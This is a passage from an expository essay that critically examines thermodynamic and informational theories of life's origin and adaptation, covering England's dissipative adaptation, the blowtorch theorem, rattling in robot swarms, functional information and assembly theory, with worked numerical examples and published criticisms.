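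England therefore expects two opposite signs of dissipative adaptation. A structure might be much better at absorbing work than a random arrangement of its parts, or much worse. He sees both in living things, which harvest energy but also protect themselves from being shaken apart. This is reasonable, but it makes the general theory hard to refute. A test has to specify in advance which sign a particular system should show. England described his speculation about life's origins as "much more a rallying cry than anything else" and called for experiments.

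More dissipation is not always better for living things either. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) find that molecular motors, daily biological clocks and the way senses adjust to a constant stimulus each work less well in some conditions when they dissipate more power.

Later summaries sometimes claim more than the equation implies. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) describes the best-adapted states as the "most likely and lasting" ones, and says they tend to have absorbed and dissipated exceptional amounts of work. Reaching a likely and lasting state can indeed require dissipating work. Suppose a system has an even chance of reaching some outcome within an hour and one chance in a trillion of going back in the same time. If the start and the outcome are equally large, the change must release at least 27 thermal units of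 heat on average. If they also have the same energy, all of that heat must come from work. But a change that releases 27 units need not lead to a likely outcome, and the outcome may still fall apart in some other way.

### The problem of the reversal term

Crooks's relation fixes only the ratio between the chance of a transition and the chance of its reverse. Extra heat can therefore make an outcome more likely or make the return less likely. If the three-state model has no drive, and the left state is five units lower than the others but behind the same ten-unit barrier, a hop to the left releases five units of heat but is no more likely than a hop to the right. The heat only makes the return less likely, because the barrier in that direction is fifteen units, and the reversal term cancels the dissipation term.

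In the driven model, the left state is favored because the barrier and the state move together, so the return stays equally hard on both sides. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that they contrived it this way. For real matter, they assume that large collections of particles have so many possible arrangements that a great many are equally large and equally accessible. Among these, the reliable dissipators should be the most likely.

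Such groups of arrangements probably exist, but a system's possible outcomes need not all belong to the same group. Suppose one outcome releases 20 units and has a reversal probability of $e^{-30}$, while another of the same size releases only 5 and has a reversal probability of $e^{-7}$. The first outcome's greater dissipation raises its relative likelihood by a factor of $e^{15}$, but its lower reversal probability reduces it by a factor of $e^{23}$, so the second outcome is $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as likely.

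Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, quotes an anonymous referee who made a similar objection. A path that absorbs work will be more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than completely different routes from the same starting point.

Calculating the reversal probabilities would settle the matter for a particular system, but this requires knowing the rates of all the possible transitions. Perunov and colleagues admit that one might as well "run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation and just see what happens". The equation would then explain the result only after the simulation had produced it.

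Another problem is that rare paths can dominate the average of $e^{-Q}$. Suppose 999 paths in 1,000 release 20 units, and the remaining one releases nothing. The mean release is almost 20, but the dissipation term is only 6.9. An experimenter who watched a hundred runs would probably never see the path that releases nothing. Perunov and colleagues suggest averaging over only the likely paths, which restores the dissipation term to 20. But the reversal probability must then refer only to returns along those same paths, which lowers it by a factor of about 500,000, so the difficulty moves to that term.

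The same ignorance undermines confident claims that life could not have arisen. Miller uses a related inequality to put the chance of a cell forming at less than one in ten to the power of a hundred billion. England replies that such a calculation would have to specify the time available, the reaction rates and the energy absorbed along the way. He doubts that anyone will ever compute the probability accurately.

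### Landauer's blowtorch

Long before England's theory, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that no principle based on entropy production could be used to predict in general which states a driven system will occupy. In 1975 he considered a particle that can rest in either of two valleys separated by a hill, and imagined heating one side of the hill. The heat agitates the particle more on that side and makes the hill easier to climb from there, so the particle spends more time in the other valley. The heated slope changes how long the particle spends in each valley, even though the particle is rarely on the slope.

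*Heat bounds and the blowtorch theorem* (Maes and Netočný, 2012) proves a version of this for systems at a single temperature. One of its examples is a ring of three states. Suppose every clockwise hop (1 to 2, 2 to 3 or 3 to 1) releases two thermal units, and every counterclockwise hop absorbs two. If all the links are equally fast, the system spends a third of its time in each state.

If the link between states 1 and 2 is extremely slow in both directions, the system can still go from 2 through 3 to 1, which releases four units of heat, so it ends up in state 1 about $e^4$, or 55, times as often as in state 2. If the link between 3 and 1 is the slow one instead, state 2 is about 7.4 times as common as state 1. Changing which link is slow therefore changes which of the two states is more common, even though every hop releases or absorbs the same heat as before.

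Heat still limits how common one state can be relative to another. In this ring, state 1 is always between about a seventh and 55 times as common as state 2, whatever the speeds of the links. At equilibrium, all routes between two states release the same heat, so the upper and lower limits coincide and energy alone determines the ratio. The further the drive pushes the limits apart, the more the ratio can depend on the speeds.

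England's equation is compatible with Landauer's argument, because the speeds of the links affect the reversal term. But Landauer's argument rules out a general ranking of states by dissipation alone. Maes and Netočný show that, at low temperatures, a state dominates if it lasts a long time and the system can easily reach it from other states. Similarly, the abundance of things that form and perish independently equals their production rate times their lifetime.

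Landauer's argument also means that one cannot always predict how common a state is from that state alone, since changes elsewhere can affect how common it is. *Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses* (2025) notes that a local property called "rattling" nevertheless predicts the behaviour of many driven systems, including swarms of small robots.

### A minimum cost for self-replication

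In 2013, before the theory of dissipative adaptation, England used Crooks's relation to derive a lower limit on the entropy that a replicator must produce when it copies itself. If $g$ is the rate at which each replicator makes copies and $\delta$ is the rate at which each one turns back into the materials it came from, the limit is

$$\Delta S_{\text{tot}} \geq k_B\ln\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

A replicator that copies itself quickly and rarely reverts must therefore produce more entropy, which usually means releasing more heat.

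England applied this to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. As a stand-in for reversion, he estimated the chance that all the bonds holding a cell's proteins together would break in that time, and got $e^{-6.7\times10^{10}}$. The minimum is therefore $6.7\times10^{10}$ in units of $k_B$. The bacterium produces about $3.3\times10^{11}$, only about five times as much. Marsland and England concluded that most of the heat goes into making the steps of growth irreversible. Building an orderly cell from disordered food accounts for only about $10^{10}$.

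Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality behind this result but rejects its application to replicators. His main argument is that nothing can both copy itself and revert to its raw materials at constant rates per individual. Suppose a molecule turns a building block into a copy of itself. The block could also turn into the same kind of molecule without help. Because both reactions turn the same block into the same product, thermodynamics favours them over their reverses to exactly the same degree.

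Suppose copying happens 1,000 times an hour and its reverse happens once. Unaided formation must then also be 1,000 times as frequent as unaided reversion. If 100 molecules an hour revert unaided, 100,000 must form unaided. That is a hundred times as many as copying produces, so the molecule would hardly count as a replicator. The reverse of copying does not make the formula work either, because its rate per molecule rises as the population grows.

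Real replicators mostly break down into something other than their raw materials. When the RNA enzymes made by Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce copy themselves, they release a small molecule called pyrophosphate, which true reversion would consume. England used the rate of a different reaction, in which water breaks the RNA chain about once in four years for each link, and assumed that reversion was slower still. Kolchinsky cites experiments with plenty of pyrophosphate in which reversion took only about a minute per link, so a limit based on the wrong kind of breakdown can fail.

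Even where the formula holds, it may be of no use. About one in 2,000 *E. coli* cells dies per generation, from causes other than all its protein bonds breaking at once. With that death rate, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6, less than a cell gets from splitting a single molecule of its fuel, ATP. The bacterium produces more than 40 billion times that minimum.

Kolchinsky's criticism does not affect Crooks's relation or the comparison of outcomes, and it is consistent with Pross's requirement that replicators break down by a different route from the one that made them. But it removes the apparent link between how much a replicator dissipates and how well it multiplies and survives. In the earlier competition between types A and B, either type uses up all 100 building blocks that arrive per unit of time. If both break down into the same waste, the mixture gives off as much heat after selection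 has replaced A with B as it did before.

### The accelerationist reading

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants the fastest possible technological growth, cites *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* to support its programme. One of the movement's founding texts describes a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations and urges people to follow the "will of the universe". The physics does not support this prediction. The equation applies to matter with an outside drive and a heat bath, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source of work. Even for a planet, the equation does not show that life is likely, because bare rock also turns sunlight into heat. Lifeless Mercury receives about as much sunlight in total as the Earth does. If the aim were to produce entropy, dropping matter into a large black hole would achieve far more than any civilisation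 could. Even if the prediction were correct, it would not follow that people should help it come true, just as the high rate of infant death through much of history was no reason to let infants die.

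## Driven matter in simulations and experiments

England called for experiments, and researchers have since looked for dissipative adaptation in simulated springs, simulated chemicals, metal beads, protein fibrils and small robots. Order appeared in all of them, but it is harder to tell whether dissipation explains it, because an ordinary account of how fast the parts join, separate and move often does so too.

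### Springs that tune themselves to a drive

*Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) simulates 20 particles that move along a line through a fluid. Springy bonds form and break at random moments between any two particles, allowing roughly $10^{39}$ bond patterns, each with its own natural frequencies of vibration. An oscillating force pushes one particle, and the whole network vibrates through many cycles before the next bond forms or breaks.

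Without the force, the natural frequencies of the networks formed a broad hump. With it, an extra peak appeared at the frequency of the force. The driven networks also had fewer bonds on average, but undriven networks with equally few bonds had no such peak. The peak generally followed the driving frequency when that frequency lay within the hump and the fluid did not damp the vibrations too strongly. Driven networks also absorbed more work than random ones. A matching frequency does not guarantee this, because the vibration at that frequency might hardly involve the particle being pushed.

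The networks tune themselves because Kachman and colleagues gave them catch bonds, which hold more firmly when stretched. For two particles at a distance $x$, the rates are

$$\text{breaking} = r_0\,e^{-(\varepsilon+\frac12\kappa x^2)/k_BT},\qquad \text{forming} = r_0\,e^{-\kappa x^2/k_BT},$$

where $\kappa$ is the stiffness of the spring, $\varepsilon$ the energy that an unstretched bond releases when it forms, and $r_0$ a constant. A stretch that stores three thermal units of energy makes an existing bond about 20 times less likely to break. It also makes a new bond over that distance about 400 times less likely to form than one between particles that touch. Bonds therefore form when particles pass close to each other, and hold when the drive pulls them apart. Networks that resonate with the drive stretch the most, so they last longest.

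Kachman and colleagues tested whether dissipation was involved by dividing the networks into three groups according to how much work they absorbed, then following the changes from one group to another. Changes to higher absorption were harder to reverse than changes to lower absorption, and they tended to come with a larger burst of extra work while the network settled into its new way of vibrating. Dissipative adaptation requires this pattern. The burst is useful evidence because the simulation tracked it separately, but it cannot be wholly independent of reversibility, since a change that is hard to reverse must release heat.

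Kachman and colleagues then altered the bonds so that they snapped more easily when stretched. Networks that resonated with the drive now broke apart. The drive still shaped the surviving networks, by making frequencies near its own rare. The driven networks absorbed less work than undriven ones.

We could have predicted both results from how the bonds behave, without calculating any heat, but knowing only that the networks had absorbed a lot of work would not have let us predict whether their absorption would rise or fall. Kachman and colleagues were looking for rules under which absorption would rise, and they acknowledge that catch bonds do not match the usual expectation that molecular bonds break faster under strain. Their simulation shows that dissipative adaptation can happen, but not that it is common.

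The simulation changes a single network one bond at a time, and nothing in it is copied. The drive frequency also stayed constant within each run, so the tuned networks were never driven at a new one. Their bonds continue to form and break, so they would probably retune if the frequency changed, but only by repeating the same random search.

Perunov and colleagues saw a parallel in laboratory experiments in which silver nanorods assembled under light of different colours and came to resonate with the colour used. But light exerts stronger forces on particles that resonate with it, and those forces may be enough to explain which assemblies form.

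### Chemical mixtures in a difficult environment

Horowitz and England (2017), in *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, simulated a mixture of chemicals that react in randomly chosen ways. Outside sources of energy force some of the reactions, pushing them in one direction. How strongly they push depends on the concentrations of the chemicals, and only rare combinations of concentrations allow strong forcing.

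According to Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life*, the mixture had 25 chemicals and often settled into equilibrium. But it reached states of extreme forcing, in the 99th percentile of all possible outcomes, four times as often as expected. The summary published with *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks* explains that extreme forcing makes these states kinetically stable, so the mixture tends to stay in them.

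The simulation thus connects dissipation to persistence more directly than England's equation does, but it does so through reaction rates, which the equation does not supply. The physicist Michael Lässig told Quanta Magazine that the research was "a case study about a given set of rules" and that it was too early to say whether the result was general.

*Prevalence of multistability and nonstationarity in driven chemical networks* (2023) reports that random driven chemical networks readily produce complicated behaviour. This behaviour arises most easily when a network has few reactions for its number of chemicals, and catalysts also make it more likely. Unusual behaviour in a driven mixture is therefore weak evidence for dissipative adaptation unless it also depends on the drive in the way the theory predicts, as the bias towards extreme forcing does.

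The mixture has no parents or offspring, which the systems biologist Jeremy Gunawardena regards as the main gap between such results and Darwinian evolution. *Was the Origin of Life a Fluke?* points out that the simulations also did not examine how a mixture reacts to stimuli. A stable mixture would return to its old concentrations after a small disturbance, but that alone would not make it agentlike, since a marble in a bowl also returns to its resting place.

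Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?* distinguishes two meanings of "adaptation". One is the gradual fitting of replicators to a niche by natural selection. The other is an immediate physical response, such as the way a chemical equilibrium shifts to offset a change in conditions. Horowitz and England's mixtures fall between the two. They may pass through many combinations of concentrations before they settle, but they don't compete with other mixtures. England made a modest claim for the result, suggesting that early life may have got some of its order "for free" and then improved it by Darwinian means.

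### Beads that move towards a current

The most lifelike behaviour comes from metal beads in a dish of oil. In *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) applied a voltage to such a dish. The electric field makes one side of each bead positive and the other negative, so neighbouring beads attract each other. The beads joined into branching trees that carried current and moved like worms.

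Over time the trees shifted towards arrangements with lower electrical resistance, which released more heat. They moved to places where they received more energy and away from conditions that reduced the supply. Damaged trees could also re-form. No other experiment discussed here shows such a clear response to new disturbances, but this response doesn't settle whether the trees have anything like a goal. The trees copied nothing and were made of the same beads throughout.

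Kondepudi and colleagues describe this as evolution towards higher rates of entropy production. They also set out the forces at work: the applied field, the attraction between beads and the flow of the oil. These forces may explain the motion without any general tendency towards dissipation.

How a tree's resistance affects its dissipation depends on the power supply. At a fixed voltage $V$, a tree with resistance $R$ releases heat at the rate $V^2/R$, so halving the resistance doubles the heat. At a fixed current $I$, the rate is $I^2R$, and halving the resistance halves the heat. If beads still formed trees under a fixed current, they would be moving towards less dissipation, and "towards lower resistance" would be the better description of their behaviour. If they stopped forming trees, or formed ones with high resistance, the thermodynamic description would look much stronger.

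General theory offers little support for a law of increasing dissipation. In *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, Ray and Boyd (2025) considered systems that hop between states at fixed rates, and asked which distributions of probability over the states would produce entropy fastest and slowest. The fastest rate is infinite, because probability flowing into an empty state produces entropy infinitely fast for an instant. This cannot happen in a steady state, where the probabilities do not change.

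A steady state produces entropy at the slowest possible rate only if every state contributes equally. The ring of three states in the discussion of Landauer's argument meets this condition when its links are equally fast, although it never stops releasing heat. Most systems do not meet it exactly. But when Ray and Boyd generated random networks in which most states had direct links to many others, the steady states came very close to the minimum rate as the networks grew. Networks with few links per state did not come as close.

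This need not contradict Horowitz and England, whose mixtures favoured extreme forcing, because the two studies make different comparisons. Ray and Boyd hold the rates fixed and vary only how the system divides its time among its states. In Horowitz and England's simulation, the forcing changes with the concentrations, so a mixture can reach concentrations at which more energy is available. A system can therefore dissipate a lot even if it dissipates almost as little as its rates allow.

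### Fibrils that divide

Te Brinke and colleagues used England's term in the title of *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly leading to self-dividing fibrils* (2018). They studied FtsZ, a protein that many bacteria use to divide, inside coacervates, the type of droplet that Oparin proposed as an ancestor of cells. FtsZ forms filaments using GTP, an energy-rich molecule, and the filaments break up as the protein consumes the GTP. More protein arrived at the tips of the droplets than elsewhere, so the droplets grew into long fibrils, which then split in two.

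The chemists explained the growth and division by reaction rates, diffusion and capillary action, the effect that draws liquid along a narrow gap. The droplets matter because they limit how much GTP reaches the protein. The fibrils depend on dissipation, since they need a continual supply of fuel, but the explanation does not require comparing the dissipative histories of different outcomes.

This is the only one of these experiments in which the structures multiply. Like flames, they multiply without any sign of inheritance, since every fibril consists of the same protein in the same solution. The protein itself does not multiply, and it evolved by natural selection in bacteria. The experiment shows what an evolved part can do in a simple setting, but it does not show that unevolved matter would divide.

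### Rattling

England and the physicist Pavel Chvykov later proposed a quantity that does not refer to heat at all. Rattling measures how erratically a driven system moves when it is in a particular configuration. Let $q$ stand for the configuration, such as the positions and angles of all the parts. Let $C(q)$ be the covariance matrix of the velocities near $q$, which records how much each velocity varies and how far they vary together. Rattling is then

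$$R(q)=\tfrac12\ln\det C(q),$$

and the prediction is that the system will be in configuration $q$ with a probability

$$p(q)\propto e^{-\gamma R(q)},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of about 1. The formula has the same form as the equilibrium rule, with rattling in place of energy.

If only one coordinate matters, $R$ is the logarithm of the typical random speed. With $\gamma=1$, a configuration in which the system jitters a tenth as fast is ten times as common. Sand on a vibrating metal plate behaves similarly. The vibration throws the grains about where the plate moves, so they collect along the lines where it stays still.

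Rattling can also be low when parts move fast, if they move together. Suppose the velocities of two parts each have a variance of 1. If the velocities are uncorrelated, the determinant is 1 and $R=0$. If their correlation is 0.99, the determinant is about 0.02 and $R$ is about $-2$, which makes the configuration roughly seven times as common even though the parts are no slower.

In *Low rattling*, Chvykov and colleagues (2021) tested the prediction with smarticles, small robots with two flapping arms. A smarticle can barely travel by itself, but several in a ring push each other around. When their arms moved in a regular pattern, three smarticles repeatedly fell into orderly collective "dances". Configurations with less rattling were more common, roughly as the formula predicts. Making the arm movements more random destroyed the order, and changing the arm pattern affected which dances appeared.

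The experiment supports the idea that a drive can select configurations matched to it, but not that this selection favors high dissipation. The prediction uses only the observed motion, and the same configuration can persist whether it absorbs much work or little. The robots also do not copy a successful dance. A group given a new arm pattern has to find a new calm configuration by chance, and the old one may offer no advantage.

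### When staying put is enough

A system may be calm in some configuration and yet almost never get there. In *A local–global principle for nonequilibrium steady states*, Calvert and Randall (2024) worked out when this spoils the prediction. For a system that hops between states, the long-run share of time in state $x$ is

$$\pi(x)\propto a(x)\,\tau(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the share of all hops that end in $x$, and $\tau(x)$ is the average length of a stay. This is the formula for the abundance of stars or snowflakes again, with arrivals as the production rate and the stay as the lifetime. Rattling is a local measure, which means that one can find it by watching the system near a single state. It captures the length of the stay but not the number of arrivals, which can depend on every other state.

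Landauer's ring shows the difference. Suppose the link between states 1 and 2 is extremely slow, and hops on the other links occur at rate $e$ in the direction that releases heat and $1/e$ in the other. The shares are then as follows.

| State | Average stay | Share of arrivals | Share of time | Share predicted from the stay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 44.0% | 86.7% | 79.7% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 6.0% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
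| 3 | 0.32 | 50.0% | 11.7% | 9.5% |

Ranking the states by length of stay alone correctly puts state 1, the most common, first. But it puts state 2 slightly above state 3. The system spends more than seven times as long in state 3 as in state 2 in total, because it enters state 3 much more often.

How well the prediction works overall depends on how much each factor varies between states. If $s$ is the standard deviation of $\ln\tau$, $u$ that of $\ln a$, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two logarithms, then the correlation between $\ln\tau$ and $\ln\pi$ is

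$$\frac{s+\rho u}{\sqrt{s^2+u^2+2\rho su}}.$$

If arrivals vary half as much as stays and the two are unrelated, the correlation is 0.89, so the local measure predicts the steady state very well. If arrivals vary twice as much as stays, the correlation falls to 0.45. With that same variation, it is zero if the system also tends to stay longest in the states it reaches least often, with $\rho=-0.5$.

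Calvert and Randall applied this analysis to random walks and to models of disordered magnets and animal group behavior. They found that rattling works for more systems than its proponents had claimed, but for different reasons. It also works for many systems at equilibrium, which weakens the case for treating it as a special law of driven matter. Where it works, it does so mainly because some states last much longer than others. Differences in how often the system reaches each state matter less.

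Later research still relies on simulated systems. For example, *Emergent order from mixed chaos at low temperature* (2025) cites the robot experiment, but its own data come from computer simulations.

### Quantum versions of the theory

Two theoretical papers extend dissipative adaptation to quantum systems, and neither reports an experiment. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* deals with absolute zero, where the usual equation breaks down because it divides by the temperature. Its model has two low-energy states, $a$ and $b$, and an excited state. A single photon can lift the system from $a$ to the excited state, and the system can then fall to either $a$ or $b$. A system already in $b$ does not interact with the photon, so it stays there.

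The probability of moving from $a$ to $b$ is

$$p_{a\to b}=\frac{\Gamma_b}{\Gamma_a+\Gamma_b}\,\frac{\langle W\rangle}{\hbar\omega},$$

where $\langle W\rangle$ is the average work absorbed, $\hbar\omega$ is the photon's energy, and $\Gamma_a$ and $\Gamma_b$ are the rates at which the excited state falls to $a$ and $b$. The probability grows in proportion to the work, whereas work enters the classical equation through an exponential.

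If the two rates are equal and the photon has a very precise frequency, the transition is certain, and the formula implies that the work is twice the photon's energy. Energy is still conserved, because the paper treats all the light the system gives off as heat, including light that goes back where it came from. The relation between work and adaptation therefore depends partly on how one defines work. The result also has a familiar kinetic explanation in optical pumping, which physicists have used since the 1950s to collect atoms in states that a particular light source cannot disturb.

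*Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* allows for higher temperatures and models a particle that tunnels between two valleys while a drive tilts them. The chance of crossing depends only on the part of the work associated with tunnelling and on how that work adds up over time. Strong driving may trap the particle in the higher valley with no clear increase in absorbed energy, and the paper leaves open whether work or unequal rates explain this trapping.

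It also cites a 2023 paper by Mandal, Sen and Astumian on why enzymes drift along a gradient of the chemicals they react with. Enzymes have to dissipate energy to stay unevenly distributed, but their rates of binding and release determine which way they drift. By the paper's analysis, enzymes accumulate where they diffuse most slowly, whether or not they dissipate more energy there.

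## Selection for function and functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023), a group led by the mineralogist Robert Hazen and the astrobiologist Michael Wong proposed a new law of nature for stars, minerals and living things. They look for adaptation in a kind of information, which they expect to increase wherever selection acts, whereas England had looked for it in the heat that matter releases.

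Wong and colleagues start from three features that they think all evolving systems share. Such a system has many parts that can combine into a vast number of configurations. Some process keeps producing different configurations. Some configurations are more likely to persist than others, which Wong and colleagues attribute to "selection for function".

They distinguish three kinds of selection. The most basic favours static persistence, in which the same object lasts. To explain why anything lasts, they imagine a universe without barriers, where all matter would go directly to equilibrium. In the real universe, barriers such as electrical repulsion stop hydrogen nuclei from quickly fusing into iron.

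The second kind of selection favours dynamic persistence, in which a process continues while material passes through it, as in a star or a hurricane. Wong and colleagues call a process a function if it affects the system or its surroundings, and selection favours functions that help the system persist. The basic functions they identify are dissipation, autocatalysis, homeostasis (keeping internal conditions steady) and information processing.

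The third kind of selection is supposed to favour systems that keep inventing new functions, because they may discover new sources of energy or new ways to survive. This claim is the least well supported of the three. An inventive system lasts longer only if its helpful inventions outweigh its harmful ones, and Wong and colleagues don't show that they usually do. They mention that human inventiveness could lead to self-inflicted collapse.

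### Counting configurations

The biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information in 2003. One first chooses a function $x$ and a degree $E_x$ to which something must perform it. If $N$ configurations are possible and $M(E_x)$ of them perform the function at least that well, the functional information in bits is

$$I(E_x) = -\log_2\frac{M(E_x)}{N}.$$

RNA has four kinds of unit, so there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of length ten. Suppose 1,024 of them bind to a target molecule with at least moderate strength. That is one sequence in 1,024, so binding at least this strongly has 10 bits of functional information, and finding such a sequence by random trial would take about a thousand attempts. The number of bits depends on the function and threshold chosen.

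| Requirement | Sequences that meet it | Functional information |
|---|---|---|
| Bind target A at least weakly | 65,536 | 4 bits |
| Bind target A at least moderately | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Bind target A as well as the best sequence | 1 | 20 bits |
| Bind target B at least moderately | 262,144 | 2 bits |
| Bind target C at least moderately | 0 | undefined |

The best binder of target A has 20 bits of functional information for that task, but it might also bind target B, for which it would have only two. A molecule's functional information therefore depends on the task, unlike its mass. It also depends on the surroundings, since a sequence that binds well in cold water may not bind at all in hot water.

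A sequence of length ten can carry at most 20 bits of functional information for any function. Wong and colleagues conclude from this that if some of the molecules needed for the origin of life were that short, a local pool would probably have contained every possible sequence, so their appearance would have required no luck.

According to the law of increasing functional information, "the functional information of a system will increase" if "many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions". Wong and colleagues use "evolve" to mean this increase. They name two possible causes, selection for a higher degree of function and growth in the number of possible configurations.

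The best evidence comes from the laboratory. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* describes how Szostak made many short RNA molecules, selected those that bound to a target, mutated them slightly and selected again. The functional information of the best binders rose towards the theoretical maximum. In 2007 Hazen and Szostak found a similar rise, sometimes in sudden jumps, among computer programs that evolved by mutation to carry out calculations. But in both cases each round began with altered versions of the previous winners, so these experiments don't show what selection can do without copying.

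Functional information can also rise when every configuration is a new random attempt, but much more slowly. The best of a thousand attempts has about 10 bits, the best of a million about 20 and the best of a trillion about 40, so each extra bit requires twice as many attempts. The phrase that opened the combination lock has 108 bits. A search that keeps partial successes can find it, but random attempts would take far too long. Functional information increases in both kinds of search, so the law doesn't distinguish between them.

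### Elements and minerals

Stars begin as mostly hydrogen and helium. Fusion turns hydrogen into helium, and in stars at least as large as the Sun it also makes carbon and sometimes heavier elements. Exploding stars and colliding neutron stars supply the rest of the more than 100 elements and roughly 2,000 isotopes. Wong and colleagues regard this as the selection of stable arrangements of protons and neutrons. Stability explains part of it, since helium outlasts hydrogen in the core of a star like the Sun. But uranium exists, despite being less stable than iron, because violent events produced it and it decays slowly. The list of elements has grown mainly because new ways of making them have appeared.

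About 20 kinds of mineral condensed from the gas around ageing stars, and mineralogists have now identified more than 5,900 on Earth. Melting, crystallisation and contact with water each produced new kinds. So did life, especially after photosynthesis added oxygen to the air. The oxygen made new compounds possible and reacted with many existing ones.

New minerals often form when earlier ones are altered, so each stage builds on the last. In this respect the Earth's crust is more like the lock whose wheels stay in place than like a beach. But the crust accumulates only variety, and one with 5,900 minerals is not better at anything in particular than one with 20.

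Counting minerals doesn't measure functional information either. Wong and colleagues cite research showing that the average chemical and structural information in minerals has risen over billions of years, but that quantity doesn't depend on any function. Functional information might not have risen with it, because it can rise or fall as more structures become possible. Suppose that 1,000 mineral structures are possible and ten of them withstand weathering for a million years. The functional information for withstanding it is then 6.6 bits. If another 1,000 structures become possible and none is that durable, the figure rises to 7.6 bits, although no mineral has become tougher. If 90 of the new structures are that durable instead, it falls to 4.3 bits.

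Hazen told Quanta Magazine that "function", even for a rock, implies only that some selective process favours one entity over many other possible combinations. He and his colleagues accept that nonliving examples such as stars and minerals seem to approach a limit, whereas life keeps finding new possibilities. They suggest that this is partly because living things, unlike stars, process information.

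### What assembly theory means by selection

Assembly theory, presented in a prominent journal in 2023, also uses the word "selection" very broadly. The chemist Lee Cronin, the astrobiologist Sara Walker and their colleagues originally developed it to look for signs of life on other planets. It doesn't require anyone to specify a function.

Assembly theory's main quantity is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from its basic parts, reusing anything already built. A string of eight As has an index of three, because you can join two As, then two pairs, then two groups of four. A string of eight different letters has an index of seven. The theory also uses the copy number, which is the number of identical objects found. A complicated molecule found once might have formed by chance, but a million identical ones suggest that something makes them repeatedly.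 Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, say that the two numbers together distinguish complexity due to selection from random generation.

Jaeger (2024), in *Assembly Theory*, thinks the method is promising but that its proponents have badly oversold it. They use "selection" to mean only that complex objects are more abundant than expected from the basic rules. Natural selection can cause this, but so can self-organisation, as in candle flames, energy barriers that slow some reactions more than others, chance events in a small system, or a cause the modeller forgot to include. The method cannot distinguish between these causes, so Jaeger calls the proponents' talk of biological function "completely vacuous".

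The later summary by Kempes and colleagues doesn't remove the difficulty, because a process can be far from random without selecting anything. A mineral surface that favours one reaction could produce many identical molecules. Assembly theory may still be useful for finding things that need an explanation. But under the theory, any abundance of complex objects is evidence of selection, however it arose, so the theory cannot help decide whether persistence without copying is enough to produce them.

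Jaeger ends by recommending Wong and colleagues' proposal, which he finds more careful and more precise about its terms, though he also criticizes it.

### Complexity is a different thing

In *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, Root-Bernstein (2024) criticized Wong and colleagues. She thought that their phrase "selection for" does not match how selection works in biology, that complexity evolves like any other trait, and that they had ignored how common simple things are. She also called their view anthropocentric.

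In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) treat the first point as a matter of wording. They agree that no agent steers evolution, and say that information does not drive evolution, just as mass does not drive gravity. They accept that most of the universe is simple, and explain that some evolving systems approach a limit. They add that bacteria look simpler than they are because most live in communities that share nutrients and divide up tasks. They also deny ranking humans above other products of evolution.

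The reply answers the objections about agents and humans fairly well. Its answer about bacteria is weaker because it shifts from the cell to the community. If we can always move to a larger system when a smaller one hasn't become more complex, it is hard to see what would count against a general increase in complexity.

In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), the evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch attacks both assembly theory and the law of increasing functional information. He accuses their proponents of ignoring a century of theory about how mutation, selection and chance interact. *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reprints long passages from his paper and mostly agrees with him.

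Lynch's examples show that natural selection doesn't steadily increase complexity. Parasites tend to lose genes. Animals can no longer make several amino acids that their ancestors could. Animal and plant cells have more elaborate machinery for building proteins than bacteria do, but it is no faster or more accurate.

He also explains how complexity can grow because selection is weak. Suppose a gene that works in both the liver and the brain is accidentally duplicated. One copy then loses its ability to work in the liver, and the other loses its ability to work in the brain. The animal now needs two genes to do what one did before. This is a slight disadvantage, so selection would tend to remove the change from a large population, but in a small one the change can spread by chance.

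Some of these criticisms are mistaken. Wong and colleagues define functional information, and they say explicitly that a genome can gain it as it shrinks, for whatever function selection favours. Spiegelman's shrinking RNA would be an example. The duplicated gene doesn't contradict the law either, because the animal performs the same functions no better than before.

But if simpler and more complex organisms can both have gained functional information, then growing complexity is not evidence that functional information has grown. Much of the law's appeal comes from the long progression from hydrogen to minerals to animals, which is a history of growing complexity. Supporting the law would require measuring functional information itself.

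### Whether the law could fail

Functional information can rarely be measured, because doing so requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs the function. Hazen concedes that for most physical objects nobody could calculate this even in principle. He compares the problem to the asteroid belt, whose exact motion is also beyond calculation, although engineers can steer spacecraft through it. The asteroid problem is easier, though, because astronomers know the equations and can check their approximations against where the asteroids go. For a living cell, nobody knows even roughly what fraction of possible configurations would perform the function as well. Walker, who has a rival theory, told Quanta Magazine that she did not see how an experiment could show the law to be right or wrong.

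There is also a logical difficulty, which would remain even if functional information were easy to measure. By the formula, functional information can never fall when the required degree of function rises. If "undergo selection" means that the system's degree of function rises, then by definition its functional information rises or stays the same.

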